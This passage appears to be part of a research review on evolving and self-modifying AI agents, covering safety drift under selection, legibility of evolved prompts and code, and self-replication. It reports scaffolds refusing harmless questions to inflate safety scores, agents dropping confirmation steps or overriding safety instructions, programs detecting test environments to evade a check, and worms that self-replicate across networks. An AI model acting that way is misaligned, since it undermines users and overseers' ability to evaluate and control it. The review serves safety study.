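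| Benchmark used in the search | Safety of its best starting scaffold | Safety of the evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 31.2% | 39.4% |
| Multi-task (MMLU) | 17.8% | 58.0% |
| Science (GPQA) | 55.6% | 43.8% |

They conclude that ignoring safety creates no strong push towards safe or unsafe behaviour. The figures fit that conclusion, but safety still changed a lot in individual searches, rising by 40 points in one and falling by 12 in another, with margins of error of only about four points. Drift would produce large changes with no common direction, although three searches are too few to rule out a weak push either way. Scaffolds from the original ADAS work, which also ignored safety, gave safe responses 57.0% to 76.4% of the time, more than any of the three starting scaffolds in the table.

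### What agents learn from harmless tasks

An agent can also become less safe by recording its own experience, without any selection between variants. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven models store lessons from harmless web and household tasks, while the models' weights stayed the same. The agents built on all seven models then carried out more harmful requests on all three of the study's safety benchmarks.

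To check whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. On one web benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without lessons, 51% with lessons and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the lessons caused nearly all of the rise. The lessons cover how to complete tasks but contain little about when to refuse, which makes the agent more inclined to act. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse some harmless requests.

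Part of the increase came from greater competence. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the lessons corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had seemed safer before partly because they couldn't complete the task.

Even a model that almost always refuses harmful requests can come to refuse far fewer of them. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B write down strategies during three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of the replies that weren't refusals contained no harmful code. Telling the model to treat the strategies as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

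*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the file-deletion example. Its agents work as personal assistants and edit their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback on ordinary tasks. Some edits turned a demand for speed or completeness into permission to skip confirmation. One agent changed a tool so that it hid private details only on request instead of by default. In other cases, the original safety instructions stayed in the prompt but the agent gave priority to a newer rule for all future tasks, so checking the prompt for the original wording would not reveal that the agent had stopped following it.

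Das and colleagues' main result overstates how much the edits matter. The evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unevolved agents failed none, but the researchers had searched for tests that only the evolved agents would fail. Across all 3,435 attempts in that search, the evolved agents failed 32% and the unevolved ones 24%. Even this difference may be too large, because the search kept revising the tests to make only the evolved agents fail.

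### Putting safety into the score

Rosser and Foerster also ran searches that scored both capability and safety. These searches grouped similar scaffolds and chose parents from each group's Pareto front, the scaffolds that no other in the group beats on both objectives.

The reported average safety gain of 79.4% is relative. The safest starting scaffold gave safe responses 40.8% of the time, and the best evolved scaffolds from the three searches averaged 73.2%. The paper also reports that capability stayed the same or rose. The chosen scaffolds scored slightly higher than the best starting ones on multi-task and science questions, but on reading the chosen scaffold scored 62.0, compared with 78.0 for the best starting scaffold, so the extra safety may have lowered reading performance.

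Scoring safety also let scaffolds raise their safety scores by refusing to help. Some answered "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to questions outside their field. One scaffold gave safe responses 95.2% of the time, but its helpfulness score was only 49.6%, compared with at least 85% for every starting scaffold. Rosser and Foerster used the helpfulness score to detect this behaviour and excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best one.

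Yu and colleagues tested whether safety gains carry over to new tasks. They used SecRepoBench and a second benchmark, BaxBench, in which agents write complete server programs. The table shows how many percentage points each method added, relative to the original scaffold, to the share of secure solutions (those that withstand a known attack). The held-out tasks were of unfamiliar types.

| Method and what it rewarded | SecRepoBench, search tasks | SecRepoBench, held-out | BaxBench, search tasks | BaxBench, held-out |
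|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 | +3.6 | −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 | +3.3 | +17.9 | +3.6 |
| Meta-Harness, both | +16.6 | +3.3 | +14.3 | +3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both in one score | +20.0 | 0.0 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness, both | +36.6 | +20.0 | +21.4 | +10.7 |

Each set has about 30 tasks, so one task is worth about 3.5 points. The losses in the first row amount to one or two tasks, which is only weak evidence that rewarding working code reduces security. In the next three rows, rewarding security improved results on the search tasks, but at most one task's worth of that gain carried over to other tasks.

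Harmony Harness kept about half of its gain. It maintains several scaffolds, each the best so far for a different balance between working code and security, and judges them by

g = max( λ₁(z₁ − f₁), λ₂(z₂ − f₂) )

Here f₁ and f₂ are a scaffold's scores for working code and security, z₁ and z₂ are the best scores found so far, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights for that balance. A lower g is better. Suppose the best scores are 80% for working code and 90% for security, and the weights are equal. A scaffold that scores 80% and 70% has a slightly higher average than one that scores 73% and 76%. But its largest shortfall is 20 points, on security, while the other's is 14 points, so Harmony Harness ranks the more balanced scaffold higher.

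This rule explains only part of the result, because Harmony Harness also separates general improvements from those that suit one benchmark. Yu and colleagues therefore compared several rules within the same system. On the SecRepoBench search tasks, the share of secure solutions was 56.7% before evolution and 93.3% with the Harmony Harness rule. With a rule that set a minimum standard but did not reward further improvement, the share was only 60.0%. Under such a rule, selection does not favour a safer scaffold over one that already meets the standard.

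Writing secure code is a skill, and Yu and colleagues found that better scaffolds often improved both the function and the security of code. It may be harder to reward both speed and restraint, because acts of restraint such as asking for permission can slow an agent down.

### Searches that reward failure

Genetic search has found prompts that defeat models' refusals, so selection can remove a safeguard that depends on the wording of a prompt. But these searches select for failure on purpose, so they don't show that a search for better performance would do the same.

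Even deliberate selection for unsafe behaviour doesn't always increase it much. After Rosser and Foerster rewarded unsafe responses for ten generations, the least safe evolved scaffold responded unsafely to 81.6% of harmful questions, compared with 76.8% for the least safe starting scaffold. The difference is within the margin of error.

Ordinary selection would remove a safeguard more reliably if it lowered the score by many points. Suppose two agents solve about 40% of tasks and differ only in that one asks before deleting files. If asking lowers the score by five points, the agent that asks will still score higher in about 29% of comparisons on 60 tasks, because of evaluation noise. If asking lowers it by one point, that agent will score higher in about 46%, so selection will hardly favour either agent. Unrelated edits could remove a safeguard with such a small effect on the score long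 before selection had much influence on it.

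## Whether people can read what evolution produces

Anyone can search an agent's prompt for the line "Ask before deleting files" and see whether a descendant still has it, which is impossible with a network's weights because they are billions of numbers. But an evolved prompt or program is fully legible only if a person can read the text, understand why it works and notice when a change is harmful. Many of the prompts and programs these searches produce meet some of these conditions but not all.

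### Short, long and meaningless prompts

Promptbreeder's best GSM8K prompt, the word "SOLUTION" with a stray quotation mark, is readable, but why it worked is unexplained. It was paired with a second task-prompt that was blank. The pair beat OPRO's prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", by 3.7 points, which Fernando and colleagues take as further evidence of how sensitive models are to wording. Since PaLM 2-L only continued text, the word may have worked like a textbook heading that usually comes before a worked answer, but reading the prompt more closely can't confirm that guess.

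In the best unit for AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, the first task-prompt gives sensible advice about reading the problem and choosing the right operations, but the second reads "You know what's cool? A million dollars." The unit scored 87.8%, compared with 74.4% for the improved version of Plan-and-Solve on the same model. The second task-prompt may have no effect, since the model has already produced its working in response to the first. Deleting it and scoring the unit again would show whether it matters.

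The two prompts that Promptbreeder evolved for detecting hate speech are much easier to judge. They are about 300 words long and consist mostly of ordinary definitions and criteria, so a reader who knows nothing about language models can check them like a written policy. The first prompt counts negative generalizations about a group as hate speech, while the second requires an intention to incite hatred or violence. A moderator could object to the second prompt's advice that speech meant to be "humorous or satirical may not be considered hate speech" even if its language is harmful.

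Prompts became less readable when the units also contained worked examples. The best such unit for SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, had "08-02-2013 - 09-02-2013" as its first task-prompt. In the best unit for a task that involved spelling words letter by letter, each task-prompt was a single question mark, and the unit scored 99%. Fernando and colleagues explain that the worked examples mattered more to fitness than the task-prompts, which often "drift into nonsense" as a result.

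Even a readable prompt can misdescribe what the model does. For a rhyming task, the evolved prompts tell the model to remove certain letters and add "mote", but in the three worked examples stored with them, the model answers with the original word, such as "night" for "night". Promptbreeder keeps only worked examples whose answers scored as correct, so the scoring must have accepted a word as its own rhyme. The prompts and examples together scored 100%. A reader would easily see the problem in the examples, but would miss it by reading only the instructions.

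### Agent programs and their labels

Hu and colleagues argue that agents written as code are easier to interpret, because people can often read code, and that this helps with debugging and safety. The agents from ADAS are short enough to read. The best one for ARC is a single function of about 65 lines, with a comment above each main step.

The agents' names are less helpful. Two of the three best maths agents were called the "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop" and the "Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop". "Multimodal" normally describes a system that handles images or sound as well as text, but these agents ran on GPT-3.5 and answered written questions. In the code of a similar agent, the "Verified Multimodal Agent", the word refers to a "visual representation" of the problem. The agent prompts the model to produce this representation, then to check it, and then to solve the problem,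 all in text. Hu and colleagues renamed one of their ARC agents because they found its original name confusing.

Comments can mislead too. The "Divide and Conquer Agent", evolved for science questions, splits a question into smaller problems. According to a comment, it then assigns each one to a specialized expert. But the code assigns them by position, so the first problem goes to the physics expert, the second to the chemistry expert and the third to the biology expert, regardless of subject. In the best ARC agent, the line that scrambles the reviewers' feedback carries the comment "Avoid redundancy", and the next instruction calls the result "structured feedback".

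A programmer can find these mistakes in a few minutes by following the code, but someone who relied on the names and comments would think both agents worked as described.

### One change from the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first change in the winning SWE-bench lineage is simple enough to explain in words. After each attempted repair, the agent lists the files it has modified. If it has modified no files, or only tests, it restores the original code and tries again. It treats a file as a test if the path begins with "tests/" or "test_" or ends with "_test.py". The reason for this check is also clear, because changing a test doesn't repair the fault that the test detects.

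The change also misses some test files. Astropy, one of the three projects used in the search, keeps many of its tests deeper in its folders, for example in "astropy/table/tests/test_table.py". That path fits none of the three patterns, so the agent would accept a repair that changed only that file. A reviewer would have to know how Astropy arranges its files to notice this. The 77 lines of tests the agent wrote for the new check don't include such a path.

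The fourth change shortens long conversations by replacing everything before the last two messages with a summary, including any earlier tool results. The text at the top of the new function wrongly describes it as keeping tool results as they are for accuracy. The first three changes came with a total of 196 lines of new tests, which help a reader see what each change should do. The last three came with no new tests, although they altered more complicated parts of the agent.

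Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". They also point out that the archive keeps a traceable record of every change. A reviewer can use it to find which edit introduced a line and which agents inherited it. The record makes six changes fairly easy to follow one at a time, but it doesn't make the final program simpler or show how the changes affect each other.

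### Growth in prompts and programs

Prompts usually get longer as they evolve. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a study of language models as scientific reasoners, found that GEPA's final prompts were about twice as long as the first ones. The researchers read the prompts and found that early versions mostly stated the task, while later ones explained methods for solving it, as a human expert might. An algebra prompt, for instance, eventually recommended Eisenstein's criterion, a standard test for whether a polynomial can be factored. Such additions make a prompt easier for a mathematician to evaluate.

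Other additions are less useful. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), the largest improvement on HotpotQA came early, and the prompt kept growing after the score had levelled off. The later edits may have been redundant or specific to the tasks used in the search.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, call this "prompt bloat". They compared GEPA with their own method on seven benchmarks, starting both from deliberately poor prompts. The table shows prompt lengths in characters, with test accuracy in brackets:

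| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 110 | 660 (96.8%) | 660 (96.8%) |
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 89 | 2,845 (44.0%) | 1,008 (44.8%) |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 187 | 2,736 (53.6%) | 1,934 (62.4%) |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 67 | 2,518 (58.8%) | 765 (60.0%) |
| Average of all seven | 214 | 1,878 (70.9%) | 1,004 (74.7%) |

The small differences in accuracy on HotpotQA and PUPA could be chance, but the differences in length are large. On those two benchmarks, about two-thirds of GEPA's text seems to have been unnecessary. Liu and colleagues think GEPA's prompts grow because it processes only a few errors at a time and adds a rule for each, without finding a common cause.

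The largest prompt in these studies comes from *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system that diagnoses errors before rewriting a prompt. On FiNER, a task of labelling financial terms, its prompt reached about 12,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 English words, while two other search methods levelled off near 3,000 tokens. The prompt overfitted as it grew, gaining more and more rules for telling similar labels apart. The system instructs the model to keep all existing rules from the parent prompt, which may have contributed to the growth. It also instructs the model to avoid bloat, but the prompt can hardly get shorter if every rule is kept. On AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated apps, the same system found the shortest prompts, at about 1,500 tokens, because its diagnosis led to a specific fix.

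In the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, programs for programming contests hardly grew, though they were already long at the start. The typical best program for a mathematical problem ended up 1.33 times as long as the first one and contained 1.70 times as many numbers. Extra numbers can make a program harder to understand even if every line is readable, because the code rarely includes a reason for choosing 0.99988 over 0.99992.

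Code can grow much more when nothing selects for quality. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) had models revise their code repeatedly in response to vague requests for improvement. Claude's code became more than 40 times as long, and GPT-OSS-20B's more than 34 times, without becoming more correct. The experiment had no population and no selection between variants, so it is evidence of models' tendency to elaborate rather than of what evolution does.

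People also write long prompts. *Textual User Taste* (2026), by the developers of a recommender system, reports that an automatic optimizer produced a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, a third of the length of their best hand-written one.

### Rewarding simplicity

ESPO keeps prompts short without subtracting a length penalty from their scores. It first groups all the training errors into three to seven patterns, then produces new prompts through four kinds of rewriting. One kind merges overlapping rules without making the prompt longer, and another softens or removes rules that apply too often. If two prompts do equally well in the final selection, ESPO picks the shorter one.

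*SPLICE* (2026) instead penalizes length. If the penalty were one percentage point per 1,000 characters, a new rule of 500 characters would have to raise accuracy by more than half a point to be worth keeping. The penalty favors deleting text that doesn't raise accuracy, such as the remark about a million dollars.

Penalizing length could also lead the search to delete a safety instruction such as "Ask before deleting files" faster than drift would, if the benchmark never tests whether the agent asks. SPLICE addresses this by letting users freeze parts of a prompt so that they can't be edited.

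Short text can also be hard to understand. The prompt "SOLUTION" is among the shortest in the field and one of the hardest to explain. In code, the easiest things to cut are comments, descriptive names and tests, which help a reader but seldom affect the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that even a short rule can contain a memorized identifier or a shortcut that raises the score. It suggests requiring a general principle alongside each new example, which gives a reviewer something to challenge. It also recommends recording the total change since the start, because many small edits can add up to a large one even if each stays within a limit.

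### Whether reviewers notice harmful changes

There is little direct evidence on how often people or models catch harmful changes in evolved agents. Pelleriti and colleagues found that a language model and a human mostly agreed on how to classify edits, but recognizing a bug fix is easier than recognizing a harmful edit. Yu and colleagues calibrated their model judge on overfitting they had planted themselves. Zhang and colleagues found a reward hack by reading an agent's code, but they knew how the detector worked and had a suspicious perfect score to explain.

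A better test would mix harmful changes with ordinary ones from a real search and ask reviewers to sort them without seeing the scores. Some of the harmful changes should look like routine tidying, and some should do damage only when combined with an earlier edit. The share of harmful changes that reviewers catch would show how well reading protects against them. The test should also count the good changes that reviewers reject, because those improvements would be lost.

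### Why legibility may last, and what could wear it away

Evolved agents are readable mainly because language models learned to write from human text and code. The models use familiar words, divide programs into functions and add comments without being rewarded for it. Selection also somewhat favors code that a model can follow, at least in self-editing systems, because a model that misunderstands the code it is editing is likely to break it.

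The pressure towards readable code is weak in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because an agent's broken children don't reduce its chance of becoming a parent again. It also favours code that models can read, and people may not be able to read that code. A model can take in a 12,000-token prompt in seconds, while a person would need more than half an hour and might still not notice that two rules conflict. As models improve, they may be able to maintain programs that are too long or too intricate for any person to review.

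The number of changes is a problem even if each one is clear. The runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected produced 10,672 different programs, or about 88 per run. At five minutes each, reading the programs from one run would take more than seven hours. A typical winner was four to six edits from the start, so reading only those edits would usually take 20 to 30 minutes. But if agents kept evolving while in use, each new winner would need another review, and reviewers would increasingly have to rely on models' descriptions of their own changes.

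## Scoring well on a benchmark and surviving without one

Reviewing an evolved agent is useful only if people can still decide whether it gets copied. They can in the systems described so far, because the experimenters' program scores each agent and produces offspring from those that score well. An agent's benchmark fitness is this score. Its survival fitness would be the number of working copies it leaves using resources it has to obtain itself, such as computing time and storage. An agent with high benchmark fitness can still be unable to survive on resources it obtains itself.

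### Two agents that pay their own way

Suppose two agents have to pay for their own computing, and each solved task earns 5 credits. Agent A solves more tasks, but each attempt costs it more. The average gain per attempt is

g = p × v − c

Here p is the agent's success rate, v is the payment for a solved task, and c is the cost of an attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 40% |
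| Cost per attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Average earnings per attempt | 2.5 | 2 |
| Average gain per attempt | −0.5 | +1 |

Agent A scores higher on the benchmark, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule would make it almost twice as likely as B to become a parent. But if A starts with 100 credits, it runs out after about 200 tasks. If a new copy costs 100 credits, B can pay for one after 100 tasks. Its copies can do the same, so ten rounds of copying would produce more than 1,000 copies.

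Whether B is fitter than A depends on the payment for a solved task. If it were more than 6 credits, A would also make a profit, and above 20 credits A would earn more per task than B. A benchmark score leaves out both the payment and the cost. Costs can differ this much in practice, as they did between two of Xu's searches, where the difference was more than threefold.

### What the experiments supply free

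The Darwin Gödel Machine gives its agents several things that they would otherwise have to find or do for themselves:

- **Computing.** The experimenters pay for the model and the machines, and an agent that uses more of either has no fewer children.
- **Copying.** The outer program duplicates the parent's files and starts the child. The parent only writes the change.
- **A sandbox.** Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with limited network access and a strict time limit. This protects the host computer from the agents, but it also gives each agent a clean, working machine that nobody is trying to take away.
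- **Quick scoring.** An agent gets a score within hours, and o1 diagnoses one of its failures.
- **Rescue from the archive.** An archived agent is a set of files that uses no computing while it waits. A weak variant can therefore have its first child dozens of iterations later, when an agent that had to pay for its own computing might have run out of money.

The closest thing to a survival test is the Darwin Gödel Machine's check that a child agent can still edit code, since an agent that fails it has no descendants. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of children passed, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. Suppose each agent could make only three attempts at producing a child. It would leave an average of 1.54 working children at the higher rate, so its lineage would tend to grow, but only 0.98 at the lower rate, so its lineage would eventually die out. The system's rule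 for choosing parents does not take this difference into account.

Passing the check is still much easier than surviving. The child has to edit files in a folder someone else has prepared, but it doesn't have to find a computer, install a model there or keep it running.

### Selection without a score in Tierra and Avida

Programs can evolve without a benchmark. Thomas Ray, an ecologist, showed this around 1990 with Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held self-copying programs. Ray wrote the first one by hand, an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Tierra introduced random errors, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally the oldest first. Nobody scored the programs. Those that copied themselves quickly and avoided deletion became common.

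Shorter programs soon evolved because they had less to copy. Some were parasites of about 45 instructions that had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to them. A parasite tested alone would have failed to copy itself, yet parasites spread when hosts were present. Survival fitness therefore depends on what else is in the environment, and a benchmark that tests one agent at a time can't measure that.

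Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, also contains self-copying programs, but experimenters can give extra processor time to programs that perform logical operations. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it in 2003 to study how complex abilities evolve. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded.

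Ofria also found that programs can evolve to pass a test while still doing what the test was meant to prevent. He wanted to prevent mutations that made programs copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that copied faster. Copying rates still rose, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test environment's inputs and stop copying themselves there.

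These worlds show that selection can work without a score, but the programs in them didn't have to pay for computing either. Copying an 80-instruction program takes a tiny fraction of a second, so a population could go through many generations overnight.

### From evolving agents to evolving populations

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that it typically favours selfish species over those that are altruistic towards other species. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines selfish traits as ones that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can have such a trait without hostile intent, as when it helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs.

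The worry about populations outside human control is a more specific version of this argument. It needs four premises:

1. Changes to an agent are heritable.
2. Agents can make copies and changes unaided.
3. The environment gives usable feedback, so that better variants become more common.
4. Lineages last long enough for changes to accumulate.

There is good evidence that changes to agents can be inherited. Agents can also copy themselves and edit their own code, but researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately and under easy conditions. The evidence on feedback and long lineages is much weaker.

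### Heritable changes

The evolutionary searches provide most of the evidence for the first premise. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent, for example, kept roughly 60% of its measured gain on tasks not used in the search.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic of whether small models could install themselves on cheap devices. One difficulty is getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), small models managed this 45% of the time in the first generation, and as much as 84% of the time when earlier copies left notes for later ones. The notes improved the later copies' performance without any need to change their weights.

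This inheritance is Lamarckian, and it can improve a lineage without selection between variants. But 84% is the highest figure from the later generations, so it probably includes some luck. Notes about one kind of device also may not help with another.

### Copying and editing without help

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, replicating onto other computers, and persisting there. The five leading models they tested succeeded on many components but posed no credible threat. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access. One RepliBench task tests whether a copy can make a further copy,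 which a lineage requires.

Models improved quickly after that. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that by May 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, had completed the whole process against simple targets, and that the strongest models succeeded much more often. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success rates rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months.

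*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between computers. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. In seven days, it took control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4. It ran on the computing power of the machines it had taken over, so it needed no company to host its model.

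Zhou and Freeman's test used eight simulated Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), seven in the other. But it installed a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on each device. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them, so the installed copies would probably have needed GLM-5.2's help to continue the lineage. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

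The test conditions also favored the programs. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the missing login makes their results an upper bound. Zhou and Freeman also write that there is not yet "a full rogue replicator".

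Kurtzer's point about the instruction to spread matters less for evolution than for whether AIs will try to escape, because selection doesn't depend on who started a lineage. An instruction to spread is a heritable line of text, and copies that lose it would leave fewer descendants. Selection would therefore protect that line, but not a safeguard that has no effect on the score.

The premise also holds that agents can improve themselves unaided. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents relied on o1 to choose their changes, but the agents in *Hyperagents* chose their own. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to be relevant to self-replication, improved a scaffold in Evo-Bench, though it had scores from 160 tasks to learn from.

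The worm built by Guan and colleagues worked out a separate attack for each machine, but the researchers had written its scaffold. They measured how far the worm spread but did not test whether better versions of its code displaced worse ones. Zhou and Freeman's notes come closer to showing replication and improvement together, although they improved only one step of the process.

### Feedback outside a benchmark

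An agent outside the laboratory would get quick feedback on some things, such as whether a program starts or a command returns an error. The worm used such feedback to revise its approach. It also read public information about three weaknesses disclosed after its model's training had ended, and exploited them. Each copy can therefore adapt within a task even if its code never changes.

It is much harder to find out whether a code change helps a lineage survive than whether it raises a benchmark score. A copy may disappear because of a bad edit or because the owner unplugged the device, and a lost copy can't send back a log that another model could use to find the cause.

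Natural selection works without anyone identifying the cause. In a population of many thousands, luck largely averages out, so even a small advantage tends to spread. Among 20 copies, about the number the worm produced, chance would often eliminate a slightly better variant.

Computing power is another limit. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, at 0.39 tokens per second. Writing one agent in *Hyperagents* took about 330,000 tokens. At the boxes' speed, that would take almost ten days, not counting testing. It could take less time, because many of those tokens are text the model reads, which is faster than writing, and because several groups of boxes could share the work.

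A large population of copies would have more computing power in total. A real network of hijacked devices, called Kimwolf, had reached two million devices. According to Wallstreetcn, Zhou and Freeman estimate that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies, with a combined output similar to that of 40 Nvidia H100 chips. That would be enough for a modest evolutionary search, but only if copies scattered over many home networks could coordinate it.

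Such a population could also fill the available devices before selection had much effect. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If it were three days, growing from one copy to 133,000 would take 17 doublings, or 51 days. In that time, even a variant present from the start that grew 10% faster would become only about 3 times as common relative to the others. After that, copies would compete for the same devices, and selection could continue for as long as the population lasted.

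### How long lineages last

The worm's longest lineage reached seven generations, and the longest in each run averaged 5.1. The Darwin Gödel Machine's winning lineage was about as long, but it came from a search that had scored 80 children and could go back to any working ancestor. Five or six generations without those advantages would probably achieve much less.

Rapid spread doesn't require long lineages either. If every copy makes one new copy in each doubling period, a typical member of the population after 17 doublings is eight or nine copying steps from the first. Many inherited changes would therefore build up only if the lineage lasted well beyond its initial spread, or if the copies also edited themselves between copyings.

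Copying and persistence are different abilities, and *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades them separately. A copy might start and then disappear when the machine restarts or someone notices it. Large models are especially easy to notice. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create suspicious traffic.

Small models are easier to hide but less capable. Saxton put a 768-megabyte model with 1 billion parameters on the computer that controls his lights, and it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist and wasn't on its list of permitted devices. A lineage built on such a model would often make mistakes when copying itself, and even more often when editing its own code.

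Dependence on a hosted model used to be a stronger reason for doubt. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sent every request to a company's servers, so the company could have stopped a lineage by closing one account. Guan and colleagues' worm shows that open-weight models remove this dependence. The most capable models remain harder to copy, because a rogue system would have to obtain their weights and find enough specialized hardware to run them.

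If small models become able to replicate, the same lack of a central server could make their lineages last. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". Long survival is still a prediction. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other systems and breaking out of containment, which AI agents have already done, from full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026.

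### Selection while people still choose

Hendrycks's argument doesn't require AIs to escape, because competing companies and armed forces copy the systems that serve them best. A company choosing between the two agents in the earlier example would deploy agent B, because B makes a profit. B's survival fitness would then come from customers, who supply the computing and the copying as experimenters do.

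While people decide which AIs replicate, they can select for safety as well as profit. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which humans penalize AIs that fail an evaluation. It examines whether these penalties produce aligned AIs or only AIs that appear aligned in the evaluation, and whether alignment lasts once replication no longer depends on human decisions. In the model's simplest case, selection favours the type with the highest growth factor.

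Whether safe AIs outgrow unsafe ones can depend on how often the evaluation catches the unsafe ones. Suppose a safe type of AI multiplies by 1.2 in each period and an unsafe type by 1.5, and humans cut the unsafe type's growth factor by 30% whenever they detect it. If they always detect it, its factor falls to 1.05 and the safe type grows faster, but if they detect it only half the time, its factor averages about 1.28 and it outgrows the safe type. The evaluation has to catch more than two-thirds of unsafe AIs to favour the safe ones.

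If people then lost control over copying, the penalty would disappear and the unsafe type would again grow faster, no matter how accurate the evaluation had been. Earlier control would still help if it had eliminated the unsafe type, but only until a later edit recreated it.
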